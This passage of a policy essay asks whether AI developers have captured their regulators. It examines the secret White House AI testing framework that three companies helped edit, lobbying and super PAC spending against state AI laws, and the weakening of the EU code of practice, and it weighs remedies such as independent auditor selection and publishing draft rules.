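The order did not require the government to publish the framework or declare it classified. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), a White House official said that even unclassified documents were not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government refused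 to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

Three of the companies subject to the framework therefore helped edit it, and the public cannot read it. That is a bad way to make rules, but it does not prove capture. The one request known to have succeeded may have been reasonable, because developers run many small experiments and the government could hardly review them all. It may also have let companies test unreviewed models on users. Outsiders would need to see the draft, the edits and the final text to judge.

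The missing incident process is just as hard to interpret, since nobody has reported whether the draft contained one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited the draft, but the exclusion of open models frees some of their competitors from review. If companies did influence this provision, it may not have been these three. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, also took part in the August meetings.

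Smaller developers see a different advantage for the large ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller labs worry customers may prefer closed models because those models appear to have government approval. Large companies could gain this advantage without asking for it.

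The administration has also acted against the leading developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. Officials separately asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. An agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to do either. But companies have a strong reason to seek the favour of a government that can act so suddenly. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concludes that AI companies need to keep the government happy, and private bargaining over secret rules is one way to do that.

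### The rest of the record

The industry has also tried to influence which governments make the rules and who runs them. In 2025 several companies asked the White House for a single federal framework without heavy regulation. OpenAI wanted the "freedom to innovate", according to The Hill. Trump later signed an executive order against state AI regulation, which Birhane and colleagues cite as part of a wider trend toward deregulation. But an executive order cannot repeal state law, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

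Birhane and colleagues also write that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars for political campaigning. The money would go through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported in March 2026 that AI super PACs were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. The table applies Carpenter and Moss's standard to these efforts and to the European Union's code of practice.

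| Case | Is there a clear public interest? | Did oversight move away from it? | Did the industry cause the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | Only a broad one, national security | Unknown, because the text is secret | Partly. The White House accepted at least one request. |
| Shorter federal review period | Only a broad one, national security | Possibly | Unproven. Trump feared slowing AI, and officials also disagreed among themselves. |
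| Efforts to override state laws | Yes, in the state laws | Not so far in California, New York or Illinois | Companies asked for a single federal framework, but the state laws survive. |
| Political spending | It depends on the law at stake | Unknown | The intention is clear, but the effect is not. |
| EU code of practice | Yes, the AI Act names safety and fundamental rights | Yes, on human rights, according to Birhane and colleagues | Companies took part in the drafting, but their effect on each change is unproven. |

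The European code comes closest to meeting the standard for capture. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened its protections for human rights until they became optional, although the AI Act lists fundamental rights among its aims. To prove capture, someone would still have to trace those changes to companies' requests. European officials had their own reasons to want lighter rules, and the president of the European Commission has publicly called for deregulation. Because the drafts are public, researchers can at least compare them with what companies asked for, which they cannot do with the American framework.

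### Three defences of the industry's role

Experts on frontier AI are scarce, and many of the best have worked for a developer. A government that refused to hire them would know less and depend more on what companies chose to tell it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, gave up equity in the company and moved across the country to lead CAISI, the federal testing centre. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Giving up equity removes the most direct conflict of interest, so excluding former employees who do so seems too strict. A ban on working for a developer soon after leaving government would be easier to defend, though it might discourage some experts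 from joining.

Another defence is that some developers ask for binding rules that would cost them money. Such a request is good evidence of sincerity only if the rule would cost the developer more than it already spends. Anthropic's proposal for randomly assigned assessors and an agency that can block releases partly meets that test. OpenAI's plan, which leaves release decisions to the developer, would require less of OpenAI. Even a costly rule can benefit the developer that proposes it if it costs rivals more, so lawmakers should judge the rule and not the developer's motives.

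Ball argues that in recent decades the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more that lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens might press a central regulator to protect them. Such pressure would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because these groups are not the regulated industry, but it could harm the public in much the same way.

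The third defence is that companies cannot capture a regulator that does not exist. This is true in the narrowest sense, and creating an agency does give companies something to capture, as happened in offshore drilling. But companies can also lobby to stop an agency from being created, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared a lack of regulation more than excessive regulation. It is difficult to prove that lobbying caused a lack of regulation. In the United States, disagreements among officials and a sincere belief in light regulation could explain much of it.

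### Where capture is easiest, and what prevents it

Contested-norm gaps are the most exposed to capture. When a developer chooses how much risk is acceptable, no later discovery can show that it chose wrongly, because people disagree about the right answer. By contrast, if a developer fills an information gap with a misleading claim, facts may later contradict it, as may happen in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If companies block a new institution, the public can at least see that nothing exists. Disagreement about acceptable risk also makes it hard to show that a rule has moved away from the public interest. With 14 possible goals for regulation, a company can nearly always find one that its preferred rule would serve.

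The safeguard with the best evidence is changing who chooses and pays auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did. Compulsory public data also has a good record, since it let independent economists test the chemical industry's claims about Responsible Care. The evidence is weaker for giving critics a vote, as the Forest Stewardship Council does.

More conventional remedies have less support. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that making lobbyists disclose their activities would be enough. Another remedy is to invite public comments on draft rules, but businesses can use that process better than other groups. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), compared almost 1,700 comments on American federal rules with the final texts. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit businesses but not other commenters.

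Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise inside government, and independent funding for researchers and auditors. Both would make officials less dependent on companies, though no experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested either in AI. A skilled agency also needs protection from politicians. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president could use such an arrangement to favour one developer or punish another, even if the agency's scientists were independent of the industry.

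Governments could make capture easier to detect by publishing each draft of a rule, the changes that companies requested and the reasons for accepting them. Officials could redact details that would help an attacker. Publishing these records for the federal testing framework would show whether the three developers had asked for anything more troubling than freedom to run A/B tests.
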